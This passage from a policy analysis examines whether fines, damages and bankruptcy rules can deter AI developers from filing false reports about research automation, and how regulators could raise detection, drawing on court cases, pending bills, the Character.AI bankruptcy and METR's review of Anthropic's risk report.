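| RAISE Act, one later violation | $3 million | $600,000 |
| Schatz–Warner bill, one year | $91 million | $18 million |
| FRONTIER Act, one year | $365 million | $73 million |
| EU AI Act, 3% of turnover | $1.5 billion | $300 million |

A and B each stand to gain $20 billion from a false report. The EU fine, by far the largest in the table, deters only gains of up to one sixty-seventh of that amount. Under the FRONTIER Act, a single violation would have to last 100,000 days, or about 274 years, before the fine reached the $100 billion needed to deter them.

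More audits could not make up the difference. Even if the regulator caught every false report, B would pay $1.5 billion on a gain of $20 billion. C, with a gain of $2 billion, would also come out ahead. With caps this low, meeting the condition at the start of the section would require a detection probability above 100%.

For A and B, therefore, the statute limits the fine long before bankruptcy does. A $1.5 billion fine would take 0.3% of B's assets. A might have a larger turnover, but even at $400 billion a year the EU maximum would be $12 billion, which is 0.4% of A's assets and would deter misreporting only for gains up to $2.4 billion. If the law allowed a $100 billion fine, both companies could pay it and it would deter them. The statute also limits C's fine before bankruptcy does, since C could pay a year of FRONTIER Act fines with about 7% of its assets. But deterring C requires a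 $10 billion fine and C has only $5 billion, so raising the legal maximum would not be enough. C might also have less than $500 million in revenue, in which case the California and New York fines would not apply to it.

A regulator could increase the total by counting more violations. Four false quarterly reports might cost a developer $4 million in California, or $10 million in New York, where the last three would carry the higher maximum. A report with ten false figures might count as one violation or as ten. Even so, reaching the required fine for B would take 100,000 violations at $1 million each.

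Other federal proposals set minimum fines instead of maximums. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill described in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* would make the most powerful AI developers submit their models for government testing, with a minimum fine of $1 million a day. Warner's earlier bill, tracked in PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*, sets a minimum of $100,000 a day for companies that fail to register their models or give the National Security Agency early access. A minimum without a maximum would, in principle, allow a court to impose a fine of $100 billion. But these fines are mainly for developers that avoid testing or registration, and a court would probably hesitate to go that far above the minimum without clearer instructions from Congress.

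The FRONTIER Act's largest fine, up to $10 million per violation per day, would apply to developers that defy an emergency order to suspend or restrict a model. Wilful defiance would also be a crime punishable by up to ten years in prison, according to PolicyRisk's *HR9925*.

### Does a false report continue after the filing date?

The fine could be $1 million or $365 million, depending on whether a false statement "continues". Suppose B files a false report on 1 January and an examiner exposes it on 31 December. The law could be read to mean that B committed a single violation on 1 January, or that the violation lasted all year because the government was relying on a false report every day and B could have corrected it at any time.

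The wording of the FRONTIER Act gives some support to the first reading. It forbids a developer to knowingly "make" an inaccurate statement, and a statement is made on a particular day. The penalty clause counts each day a violation continues as a separate violation, but it doesn't specify which violations continue. Some plainly do, such as failing to publish a safety framework. The sponsors' summary describes the fine as $1 million "per violation per day", which doesn't settle whether a false report is a continuing violation.

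American courts have sometimes been reluctant to treat a completed act as a continuing offence. In *Toussie v. United States* (1970), the Supreme Court held that a man's offence of failing to register for military service was complete within days of his eighteenth birthday. It said courts should treat a crime as continuing only if the statute clearly requires this or the nature of the crime leaves no doubt. The case concerned the time limit for a criminal prosecution, so it is only a loose guide to civil fines, but a developer facing a fine 365 times larger than it expected would certainly cite it.

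Careful drafting can avoid the problem. Warner's bill imposes its daily fine for as long as the model remains available, which anyone can check. A reporting law could similarly provide that a violation lasts until the developer files a correction. If B filed a false report at the start of each quarter and corrected none of them, the four violations would total about 910 days by the end of the year. The maximum fine would be about $910 million, enough to deter gains of up to about $180 million.

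Daily fines can also discourage a liar from confessing. Suppose B's managers think that silence carries a 20% chance of a full year's fine, an expected cost of $73 million. Confessing on day 10 would cost them only $10 million, but from day 74 onwards it would cost more than silence. ARI's protection for good-faith corrections would not help, because the original report was a deliberate lie. A reduced fine for developers that confess before an audit would give them a reason to confess, but it would still have to exceed what they had gained from the lie. Otherwise a developer could lie until the false report had served its purpose, then confess and keep part of the gain.

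### The allegations against OpenAI

In September 2026 a dispute over SB 53 showed how little money is at stake under a $1 million cap. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times that year. As Forlini (2026) explains in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, SB 53 lets large developers write their own safety frameworks but requires them to follow what they write. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May, commits the company to assess each new model in four risk categories, including loss of control, and to assign it a tier from one to three in each.

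According to the Midas Project, OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any of these tiers. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53. It had published evaluations of the models under its Preparedness Framework, a separate internal policy. OpenAI called that policy the foundation of its approach to serious risks, but the Midas Project objects that the framework includes no assessment of loss of control.

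The allegation is that OpenAI did not follow its framework, not that it filed a false report, but the same maximum fine applies to both. If the state proved three violations, OpenAI would owe at most $3 million. If each missing tier counted as a separate violation, there would be twelve, and the maximum would be $12 million. A company with the $50 billion turnover assumed above takes in that much about every two hours. Delaying a model's release by one day to finish the paperwork could easily cost the company more than the fine.

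A small nonprofit could make these allegations because OpenAI had published both its framework and the model documents that the nonprofit compared it with. If automation reports were confidential, outsiders could not make that comparison, and detecting misreporting would depend on the regulator and whistleblowers.

### Why legislatures cap fines

Amendments to SB 53 cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and exempted reasonable statements made in good faith, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). The cut probably made little difference to the largest developers. At a detection probability of 20%, a $10 million fine would have deterred gains of up to $2 million, which is still trivial next to $20 billion.

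One reason to cap fines is that honest firms may be fined by mistake. At the 5% chance of a mistaken fine assumed earlier, a $1 million maximum costs an honest developer $50,000 per filing on average, while a $100 billion maximum costs it $5 billion. The good-faith exemption makes mistaken fines less likely, so a legislature that includes one has less need of a low cap. It could also set two maximums, a low one for careless errors and a much higher one that applies only if the regulator proves that the developer knew its report was false.

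Proportionality is another reason, and legislatures cannot simply set it aside. Article 101 requires the Commission to consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, and to keep the fine proportionate. In the United States, the Eighth Amendment forbids excessive fines, and since *Timbs v. Indiana* (2019) this ban has clearly bound the states as well as the federal government. The Supreme Court has not decided whether the ban protects companies, but Colorado's highest court held in 2019 that it does, and that a company's ability to pay is relevant.

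In the leading case, *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), the government sought to keep all of the $357,144 in cash that Hosep Bajakajian had tried to take out of the United States without declaring it. The Supreme Court held that this would be grossly disproportionate to the offence. The money was lawful, and his failure to report it had deprived the government only of information. A developer facing a $100 billion fine would make the same argument, since a false automation report also deprives the government of information.

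The comparison with Bajakajian has limits. His failure to report put nobody in danger, whereas a false report about AI research automation could leave a regulator unaware of a serious risk. B also gains $20 billion from its lie. The Court said that judges should give weight to the legislature's view of how serious an offence is, so a fine that Congress deliberately tied to the gain would be easier to defend than a huge sum reached by adding up daily penalties.

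Courts have upheld large fines on rich companies. In *Waters-Pierce Oil Co. v. Texas* (1909), the Supreme Court allowed Texas to collect about $1.6 million from an oil company for breaking competition law, most of it calculated at $1,500 a day. The Court noted that the company had been extremely profitable and had more than $40 million in property, so the fine was about 4% of its property. By this rough measure, A's required fine, at 3% of its assets, would have a precedent, but B's, at 20%, would go well beyond it. The case is old and rested on a different part of the Constitution, so it offers limited reassurance.

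The division by p may be the hardest part of the required fine to justify in court. B gains $20 billion, and the fine includes another $80 billion only because four out of five false reports would go unpunished. An economist sees this as necessary for deterrence, but a judge might ask why B should pay extra because the regulator is bad at catching liars. Better detection would make the fine smaller and easier to defend. At a detection probability of 50%, B's required fine would be $40 billion.

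### Raising the maximum without new institutions

A legislature could replace the fixed caps with a formula that existing regulators and courts could apply. The EU already uses turnover, which is easy to look up and grows with the company, but the usual percentages are too low. The AI Act's highest rate, for banned uses of AI, is 7%, and EU competition law allows up to 10%. A 10% fine on a developer with a turnover of $50 billion would be $5 billion, which would deter gains up to $1 billion. B's required fine would be 200% of turnover. The percentage is so high because B's value depends mostly on what investors expect it to earn later, and a false report protects those future earnings.

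Basing the fine on the gain avoids this problem. If the fine is m times the gain, it deters a false report when

p × m ≥ 1

At a detection probability of 20%, the fine has to be at least five times the gain. China's fines for unlicensed exports, mentioned earlier, reach that level. US federal criminal law allows a fine of twice the gross gain, which is enough only if the detection probability is at least 50%.

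The gain is hard to prove. B's $20 billion is an estimate relative to what would have happened if B had reported honestly and stopped work for six months. US courts can decline to use the twice-the-gain rule when calculating the gain would complicate sentencing too much. A reporting law could avoid some of this argument by presuming a gain, such as the amount the developer spent on the project while its false report kept the work going. If B had spent $10 billion, a fine of five times that would be $50 billion, which is half of what B's case requires but more than thirty times the EU maximum for a company of its size.

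*Disgorgement*, an order to give up the profit from a violation, is another existing remedy. Like any penalty no larger than the gain, it cannot deter a false report by itself unless detection is certain, but it does reduce the fine needed. If the regulator takes back the whole gain as well as imposing a fine, the condition becomes

p × (F + g) ≥ g, hence F ≥ g/p − g

B's required fine falls from $100 billion to $80 billion. In serious fraud cases, the SEC, whose reporting rules ARI adapted, can combine disgorgement with a penalty equal to the gain. Together these total twice the gain, so the probability of detection must also be at least 50% for them to deter misreporting.

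A developer might gain a better model from misreporting, rather than cash, and US regulators have made a company give up that kind of gain. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, a photo-storage company that had misled users about facial recognition, to delete models and algorithms it had developed with their photos. A court could likewise order a developer to delete a model it built while a false report allowed its research to continue. Staff would still remember what they had learned, so deletion would remove only part of the developer's lead.

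Deletion would be most useful against a firm like C because it doesn't depend on how much cash the firm has. If the order removed C's entire $2 billion gain and the regulator also took its $5 billion of assets, C would lose $7 billion, and the lowest workable detection probability would fall from 40% to 29%. This assumes the $5 billion excludes the value of the deleted model. Otherwise, deleting the model would also reduce what the regulator could collect.

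## Estimating what a developer can pay

Raising the maximum legal penalty matters only if the developer can pay it. Collectable assets (W) are given for the three invented developers, but a regulator has to estimate them for a real company. Debts, subsidiaries and a falling share price can make W much smaller than the company's headline value. A low W also gives a developer less reason to prevent accidents.

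### Why a firm with few assets takes too little care

The standard model of this problem comes from Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. A firm chooses how much to spend on care, x. More care lowers a(x), the chance of an accident that does harm h. (Shavell writes this chance as p(x), but it has nothing to do with the detection probability p.) Under *strict liability* the firm owes the full harm whenever it causes an accident, however careful it was. Since it can lose no more than W, it chooses x to minimise

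x + a(x) × min(W, h)

Society bears the full harm, so the best level of care for society minimises x + a(x) × h. The developer's best level of care differs from this when W is smaller than h.

Suppose an accident would do $100 million of harm. For each of three firms, the table shows the cost of each level of care plus the damages the firm expects to pay.

| Spending on care | Chance of an accident | Cost to a firm with $100m | Cost to a firm with $40m | Cost to a firm with $10m |
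|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 10% | $10m | $4m | **$1m** |
| $1m | 6% | $7m | **$3.4m** | $1.6m |
| $3m | 3% | **$6m** | $4.2m | $3.3m |
| $5m | 2% | $7m | $5.8m | $5.2m |

The firm with $100 million can pay for all the harm, so it spends $3 million on care, the level that is best for everyone. The firm with $40 million spends only $1 million. Spending another $2 million would reduce the expected harm by $3 million but save the firm only $1.2 million. The poorest firm spends nothing on care.

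Under a *negligence rule*, a firm owes damages only if it took less than due care. If due care costs $3 million, a firm that spends this much owes nothing after an accident, so its total cost is $3 million. The firm with $40 million now prefers to take due care, since its best alternative costs $3.4 million. The firm with $10 million still spends nothing on care. In this example, a firm needs more than about $33 million to choose the right level of care under the negligence rule, compared with about $67 million under strict liability.

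That advantage depends on a court knowing what due care is, which is hard to determine for a technology whose safeguards change every few months. A negligence rule also lets a careful firm ignore the remaining risk, so it may take on projects that are not worth the risk. Strict liability has a similar flaw when the firm is poor. The firm with $10 million would start any project that earned it more than $1 million, even though the expected harm is $10 million.

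Firms that could cause more harm than they can pay for have little reason to buy insurance voluntarily. In Shavell's example, someone with $30,000 in assets who could cause $100,000 of harm would spend seven-tenths of the premium covering losses that the victims would otherwise bear.

Beard (1990), cited in Che and Spier's *Strategic Judgment Proofing* (2008), later found that a firm may instead take too much care if it pays for the care out of its own funds. Victims can't take money that the firm has already spent on safety, so they in effect subsidise the spending. In the table, the effect is too small to change any firm's choice.

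### The share of a catastrophe that each developer faces

Suppose a developer files a false report, the regulator doesn't step in, and the chance of a catastrophe that would do $5 trillion of harm rises by one percentage point. The expected harm from the report is $50 billion, much more than the developer can expect to pay.

| Developer | Collectable assets | Most it expects to lose | Share of the expected harm |
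|---|---|---|---|
| A | $3 trillion | $30 billion | 60% |
| B | $500 billion | $5 billion | 10% |
| C | $5 billion | $50 million | 0.1% |

These are upper limits. They assume that a court would hold the developer responsible for the whole catastrophe and that its assets would still be there afterwards. (Trout's analysis of whether AI firms are judgment-proof comes up later, with insurance.)

Even so, damages might be enough to deter A. It gains $20 billion from a false report and expects to lose up to $30 billion, so lying doesn't pay if A thinks a court is at least two-thirds likely to hold it liable. B gains four times what it can expect to lose in damages, and C gains forty times what it can expect to lose. By contrast, the required fine would cost B $20 billion on average.

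The table also shows the most each developer would spend on safeguards that lowered the risk by one percentage point. For C this is $50 million, although spending $50 billion could be worthwhile for the world. A fine for false reports could make C report its automation honestly, but C would still have too little reason to be careful, so the regulator would have to act on what it learned.

### Why market value overstates collectable assets

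An AI developer's market value mostly reflects expected future profits, and only a small part of it is cash. In autumn 2025 Alphabet, Google's parent company, was worth about $3 trillion and held about $98 billion, roughly 3% of its value, in cash and securities it could sell quickly. Its 2024 profit was about $100 billion, so it could have paid developer A's required fine of $100 billion with about one year's profit.

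By contrast, the stand-alone developers OpenAI and Anthropic could not have paid $100 billion in late 2025 without borrowing or selling a great many new shares. A share sale in October 2025 valued OpenAI at $500 billion, but its largest funding round until then was for $40 billion. Anthropic raised $13 billion in September 2025, at a valuation of $183 billion. These figures are more than a year old, and such valuations change quickly. OpenAI's had been $157 billion a year before the October 2025 sale. A regulator should work from recent audited accounts, and a reporting law could require private developers to supply them.

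A stand-alone developer is also likely to run short of money when it owes a penalty. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) relays an argument by the journalist Jason Koebler that the leading AI companies have survived high costs by repeatedly raising new cash, while Meta and Google can also draw on advertising revenue. Investors may stop supplying cash once a developer is caught lying to a regulator, but advertising revenue would probably continue.

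Share prices can fall before a regulator sets the fine. In September 2015, Volkswagen's shares lost about a third of their value in two trading days after US regulators revealed that the company had cheated on emissions tests. Volkswagen still had factories and a large car business, and it survived to pay its penalties. A laboratory whose main assets are its researchers and its reputation might lose a larger share of its value. The prospect of that loss may deter the owners from misreporting, but the loss itself would leave less for the regulator to collect.

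Character.AI, which runs companion chatbots, shows how far a valuation can fall. It was worth $1 billion in 2023, according to Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*. It filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). It had more than $50 million of debt and a $20 million sale bid from Disney, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*.

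Character.ai failed for reasons other than a fine for false reports. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) reports that its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds". Families had sued the company over the deaths and self-harm of teenage users. But Koebler notes that the company itself said the business was unsustainable even without its legal costs. According to the court papers that Bot Mutiny describes, its monthly revenue never exceeded $5.3 million, and by August 2026 it was losing $8–9 million a month. Many employees left because they doubted it would last.

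*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company's statement on the sale, puts the winning bid for the platform at just over $32 million. Of this, $24.7 million is cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney bid another $20 million for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property and for certain legal claims. As of early December, both sales still needed court approval. Together they would bring in about $52 million, or 5% of the company's 2023 valuation.

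The company had lost part of the missing value earlier, when Google hired its founders and licensed its technology in 2024. This is a warning for regulators, because a rival can hire away the most valuable part of an AI company without buying the company or taking on its debts.

### What happens to a fine in a US bankruptcy

When a company files for bankruptcy in the United States, an *automatic stay* stops most creditors from suing it or collecting from it. The U.S. Department of Justice lists criminal cases and actions to enforce regulatory powers among the exceptions. A regulator can also enforce some orders that cost the company money. According to Lexplug's *Penn Terra Ltd. v. Department of Environmental Resources*, an appeals court let a state compel a bankrupt company to carry out an environmental clean-up. An order to stop a training run or correct a false report would therefore probably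 remain enforceable after the developer files for bankruptcy.

Bankruptcy law gives fines weaker protection. In *SEC v. Brennan* (2000), quoted in an opinion on FindLaw, an appeals court held that a regulator may obtain a money judgment against a bankrupt debtor but may not then try to collect it. According to a Senate report quoted in *Sam Daily Realty, Inc. v. Department of Commerce & Consumer Affairs*, this is because the debtor's assets are a fund for all its creditors, and a government that collected on its own would gain at the others' expense.

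Sometimes the stay covers more than collection. According to the American Bankruptcy Institute's summary, *§ 362(b)(4)*, a bankruptcy court held in November 2024 that the exception for regulators did not cover a fine on an oil and gas operator that had neglected its reporting and payment duties. The court treated the fine as damages for a past wrong. A developer could make the same argument about a fine for a report it filed two years earlier.

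If the company closes and a trustee sells everything, the law fixes the order of payment. Lenders with collateral take it or its proceeds. The rest goes out in the order set by the U.S. Code's *Distribution of property of the estate*:

1. priority claims, such as the costs of the bankruptcy and some wages and taxes
2. other unsecured claims, including those of suppliers, bondholders and victims who are owed damages
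3. unsecured claims that creditors filed late
4. fines and punitive damages, except where they compensate for an actual financial loss
5. interest on all these claims
6. the company itself, and through it the shareholders

A fine for a false report comes behind nearly every other debt. If a developer's assets sell for $5 billion, and it owes $2 billion to lenders with collateral and $2.5 billion to other creditors, the regulator can collect at most $500 million. Collateral wouldn't protect the regulator as it would a private lender because, according to a note to the U.S. Code, a trustee can cancel a lien that secures a fine.

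The low rank of fines affects deterrence less than it affects government revenue. In the example, the shareholders would have received $500 million without a fine, and the fine takes all of it. If the fine ranked first, the regulator would collect up to $5 billion, but the extra $4.5 billion would come from lenders, suppliers and staff, and the shareholders would lose the same $500 million. A higher rank could still strengthen deterrence indirectly, by giving lenders a reason to watch what the developer tells the regulator.

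A company that wants to stay in business can reorganise instead. Once a court confirms its reorganisation plan, the company no longer owes most of its earlier debts, under the U.S. Code's *Effect of confirmation*. People who go bankrupt generally still owe their government fines, but Congress has not extended that rule to corporations, as the law firm Patterson Belknap points out. A developer could therefore use bankruptcy to clear a fine while keeping its models and staff.

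There is an exception for fraud. After bankruptcy, a corporation still owes a debt to a US government body if the debt is for money, property, services or credit that it obtained by a false representation. In one case, Birch, the predecessor of the telecoms company Fusion Connect, had defrauded phone customers and agreed in 2016 to pay the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) a penalty of $4.2 million. Half was still unpaid when Fusion filed for bankruptcy in 2019. The bankruptcy court ruled that Fusion no longer owed the rest, because Birch had defrauded its customers and not the government. A district court reversed this in 2021, according to Schulte Roth & Zabel's *Appellate Court Holds FCC Penalty Claim Survives Chapter 11 Corporate Debtor's Discharge* (2021), partly because companies might otherwise use bankruptcy to escape penalties for fraud.

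It is unclear whether the exception would cover a false report on AI research automation. Birch took money from its customers, whereas a developer that hides its automation gains time to continue its research. In *Cohen v. de la Cruz* (1998), the U.S. Supreme Court tied the exception to money, property, services or credit that the debtor had fraudulently obtained. The government could reply that the lie brought in revenue from a model the developer would otherwise have had to delay, though the customers who paid for the model were not deceived about it. Courts also disagree about how broadly to read the exception. In a case that Patterson Belknap summarises, a court thought it improper to favour states' fraud claims over those of the people who had lost money.

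A company that files a fraudulent tax return still owes the tax after it reorganises in bankruptcy. Congress could add a sentence to that provision to cover fines for knowingly false reports on AI. This wouldn't help if the company sold its assets and closed, because it would have nothing left to pay the fine with.

The order of payment gives a regulator a rough way to estimate collectable assets:

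W = value of the business after the lie comes out − debts that rank ahead of the fine

Suppose the $500 billion were the market value of B's shares rather than its collectable assets, and B also had $100 billion of debt. The whole business would be worth $600 billion. If the scandal halved that value, $200 billion would be left for a fine after the debts, enough to pay the required $100 billion. If the scandal cut it by three-quarters, only $50 billion would be left, and the lowest workable detection probability would be 40%, the same as for C, instead of 4%.

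### Borrowing to keep assets out of reach

A developer can also lower W on purpose. Che and Spier call this *strategic judgment-proofing*, and they open with the example of New York taxis in the 1990s. Taxi accidents had risen by 41%, and many injured bystanders could not collect what courts awarded them. An owner's most valuable asset was the medallion, or licence, worth about $275,000. Many owners had borrowed so heavily against their medallions that little was left for victims. Large fleets also split into small companies with two or three medallions each.

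In Che and Spier's example, an owner borrows $300 to buy a taxi medallion and expects to earn $200 in fares. There is a one-in-ten chance of an accident that does $1,000 of harm. If the lender has first claim on the medallion, the victim can collect only the $200 in fares. If the victim had first claim, they could collect the full $500 from the medallion and fares, and the lender would charge about 11% interest to cover the risk. On average, giving the lender first claim leaves the owner $30 better off and victims $30 worse off.

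The secured loan can also make the owner more careful. Suppose an $18 precaution would cut the accident risk from 20% to 10%. An owner with the secured loan has $200 to lose, so the precaution saves $20 on average and is worth taking. At the higher interest rate, the owner would have only $167 to lose, so the precaution would save $16.70 and the owner would skip it. This is an argument against simply putting victims, or regulators, ahead of lenders.

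But the owner has no reason to stop borrowing at $300. An owner who borrows another $200 against the fares and spends it has nothing left to lose, and so no reason to be careful. Che and Spier therefore propose a *Limited Seniority Rule*, under which lenders would be paid before victims up to a fixed limit, such as the price of the medallion, and after them for anything beyond it.

An AI developer could do much the same with its chips and data centres. It wouldn't need to offer collateral, since fines rank behind ordinary debts in a liquidation. If C borrowed $4 billion and paid it out to shareholders, W would fall from $5 billion to $1 billion. C's expected loss from a false report would drop from $1 billion to $200 million, compared with a gain of $2 billion. B would have to borrow and pay out more than $400 billion before it could no longer afford the required fine, and it would be very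 unlikely to find lenders for that much.

Courts can reverse some payments of this kind if a company made them to cheat its creditors, or received too little in return while insolvent. Ordinary business borrowing is harder to challenge. If C borrows $4 billion to buy chips, W doesn't change at first, because the new chips match the new debt. If the chips then lose half their value because better ones appear, W falls by $2 billion, even though C wasn't trying to avoid a fine. A regulator relying on last year's estimate would miss this drop.

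### Subsidiaries and the limits of a parent's liability

The $3 trillion that makes A easy to deter belongs to a conglomerate. Suppose A runs its AI research through a subsidiary that has assets of $50 billion and files the reports. Limited liability then protects A as it would any other shareholder of the subsidiary. The required fine is still $100 billion, but the regulator can collect only half of it, so fines would deter misreporting only if the probability of detection were at least 40%. A's maximum expected loss from the $5 trillion catastrophe would fall from $30 billion to $500 million.

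Some companies have separated themselves from danger in this way. Che and Spier mention the French oil company Elf Aquitaine, which decided after a spill in the Gulf of Mexico to give up ownership of its oil before shipping it to US refineries. The wider evidence is mixed. One study they cite attributed a 20% rise in the number of small corporations between 1967 and 1980 to large companies moving risky work elsewhere, while another found that oil companies brought more of their operations together as liability increased.

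American courts can make a parent pay its subsidiary's liabilities when the parent has abused the corporate form, for example by using the subsidiary for fraud. Lawyers call this *piercing the corporate veil*. The federal law on cleaning up toxic sites offers a second route, because it makes the "operator" of a site liable. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court held that a parent is an operator only if it runs the polluting facility itself. Appointing the subsidiary's directors, approving its budget and setting general policy are not enough.

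Parent companies can still meet this test. Verrill's *Environmental and Energy Law Update* describes a case in which a court held three parent companies liable because their employees controlled a plant from day to day and had decided against extra equipment to cut its emissions. If a similar rule applied to AI, a parent could be held liable if its own staff chose the training runs or wrote the automation reports, but might not be if it left that work to the subsidiary. *Bestfoods* interpreted one statute, so an AI law could avoid this problem by placing the duty to report, and the fine, on the parent company.

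*Bestfoods* also created a natural experiment. Before the decision, appeals courts in seven of the eleven numbered circuits had held parents liable on broad grounds, such as having the power to control a subsidiary. The other four already used a narrow test, so the ruling gave new protection to parents with plants in those seven circuits and changed little elsewhere. Akey and Appel (2021) used this difference in *The Limits of Limited Liability* to measure how liability affects pollution.

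Their data cover 6,953 parent corporations from 1994 to 2003, with an average of 2.8 subsidiary plants each. They compared changes at newly protected plants with changes at plants elsewhere that had the same parent or used the same chemicals. In the five years after the ruling, the newly protected plants released 5–9% more toxic waste into the ground than the others. These plants also made 15–17% fewer changes to production processes to limit pollution. Output and employment did not change detectably, so the plants seem to have polluted more because they spent less on prevention.

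The pattern fits Shavell's model. The effect was concentrated in the subsidiaries least able to pay their debts, where the parent's liability mattered most. It was also stronger where the parent was close to financial distress or already had environmental liabilities. Investors seem to have understood that the case mattered financially to the parents, because shares in the most exposed ones rose by about 1% around the time of the oral arguments. The 5–9% rise in pollution is fairly modest, but other environmental rules still applied to these plants, and an AI developer racing its competitors may have much more to gain from skimping on compliance.

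The pollution figures in the study were self-reported. US plants tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) how much of each chemical they release, and under this programme they face penalties for false reports but no direct penalty for high emissions. The programme is a rare example of an audit-and-fine scheme that has run for decades. Akey and Appel cite an EPA audit in which the plants' estimates were within 3% of the auditors' for most industries. They also cite a study suggesting that violations came more from ignorance than evasion. This is encouraging, but a plant with high emissions has less reason to lie than a developer whose honest report could stop its research.

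### Collecting the fine before a disaster

A regulator can collect a fine while the developer is still solvent, but claims for harm often come too late. Akey and Appel list three companies that faced EPA claims for toxic clean-ups: Lyondell ($4.8 billion), Asarco ($3.6 billion) and Chemtura ($2.1 billion). All three filed for bankruptcy, and the EPA recovered only a fraction of each claim.

Victims' claims are paid before the fine, which makes the problem of delay worse. If B's false report ends in the $5 trillion catastrophe, those claims are ten times B's assets, and the regulator collects nothing. The threat of such a late fine doesn't add to deterrence either, because the damages have already wiped out the owners. If an examiner had exposed the report a year earlier, B could have paid $100 billion and stayed in business.

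Instalments are risky for the same reason. The FCC let Birch pay its penalty over five years, and half was still unpaid when Birch filed for bankruptcy. Even if a developer pays in full, a bankruptcy trustee can often recover money that the developer paid while insolvent in the 90 days before it filed, if the regulator received more than it would have in a liquidation. A regulator near the bottom of the list of creditors would nearly always have received more, so it needs to collect while the developer is clearly solvent.

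## Raising detection and stopping work when fines cannot rise

Once a fine takes everything a developer has, a regulator can strengthen deterrence only by catching more lies or by threatening something other than money. If the legislature has removed the low legal caps, so that only collectable assets limit the fine, the lowest detection probability that deters lying is about 0.7% for developer A, 4% for B and 40% for C.

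To see whether 40% is realistic, it helps to split the detection probability into three chances:

p = chance of an audit × chance that the audit exposes the false figure × chance of proving that the developer knew

Suppose the regulator audits half of all reports, an audit exposes 60% of false figures, and the regulator can prove knowledge in half of those cases. Then

p = 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.15

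At 15%, p is lower than the 20% assumed so far. B's required fine rises from $100 billion to $133 billion, which it can still pay. C expects to lose only $750 million from a lie worth $2 billion. Auditing every report would double p to 30%, which is still too low to deter C. To reach the required 40%, the audits would also have to expose 80% of false figures.

The chance of proving knowledge depends partly on how a law is worded. The FRONTIER Act bans knowing falsehoods in model reports, but it also has a clause on false statements that doesn't mention knowledge. In the text from the U.S. House of Representatives, the largest developers must hire a licensed verifier and file their own report after each assessment. Under that clause, a material misrepresentation in the developer's report carries a fine of up to $1 million a day. If a similar clause for automation figures raised the third chance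 from 0.5 to 0.9, p would rise from 15% to 27%.

### Why four checks are worth less than they seem

A developer that hides its automation usually has to keep hiding it. If each of four quarterly reports has an independent 20% chance of ending in a penalty, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.8⁴ = 0.59

That would be enough to deter C if lying for the whole year gained it $2 billion. If C gained $2 billion every quarter, the total of $8 billion would exceed its assets, and no detection probability would deter it.

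Real checks are not independent, because examiners tend to look at the same logs in the same way. If software labels AI agents' experiments as customer service and an examiner accepts the labels in January, the examiner will probably accept them in April. Suppose developers hide half of all lies so well that no check finds them, and each check has a 40% chance of catching each of the others. One check then catches 20% of lies on average, but four catch only 44%. If the later checks exactly repeated the first, four would catch only 20%.

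A second examiner with different methods may therefore add more than another visit from the first. ARI proposes that two examiners eventually cover each area of risk, that they rotate, and that any marked difference between their findings prompts a review. If each has an independent 60% chance of exposing a false figure, together they have an 84% chance. Whistleblowers are useful for the same reason, since an employee who saw someone relabel the jobs can report it without the logs. According to ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), California has no systematic way to verify compliance and must already rely on tips, media reports and the attorney general's suspicions.

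### What outside evaluators can see now

METR's assessment of Anthropic in November 2026 is probably the closest thing yet to an audit of research automation. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

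METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the pace were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

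Such a wide range would make it hard to fine anyone. If a developer reported a speed-up of 1.5 and an examiner estimated 2, the developer's figure would fall within the examiner's margin of error. Logged shares of compute would be better evidence for a penalty.

METR also thought that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that Anthropic told the public AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, which METR read, had a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but conceded that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated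 R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

None of this proves that Anthropic filed a false report. Its public wording was literally consistent with its central estimate, and it gave METR the version that contained its doubts. An honest person could have chosen either wording. A regulator in METR's position would have known that the public statement was more confident than the private one, but would still have had a weak case for a fine. Weak evidence for a report's conclusion doesn't prove that the company lied either. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because a staff survey offered little evidence about the overall risk.

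Anthropic redacted much of the evidence, but METR kept the right to disclose the redactions and say whether its findings depended on them. METR said much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Redactions prevent outsiders from checking the reasoning, but under the FRONTIER Act, the Department of Commerce and the attorney general could ask for the unredacted assessment and its supporting materials.

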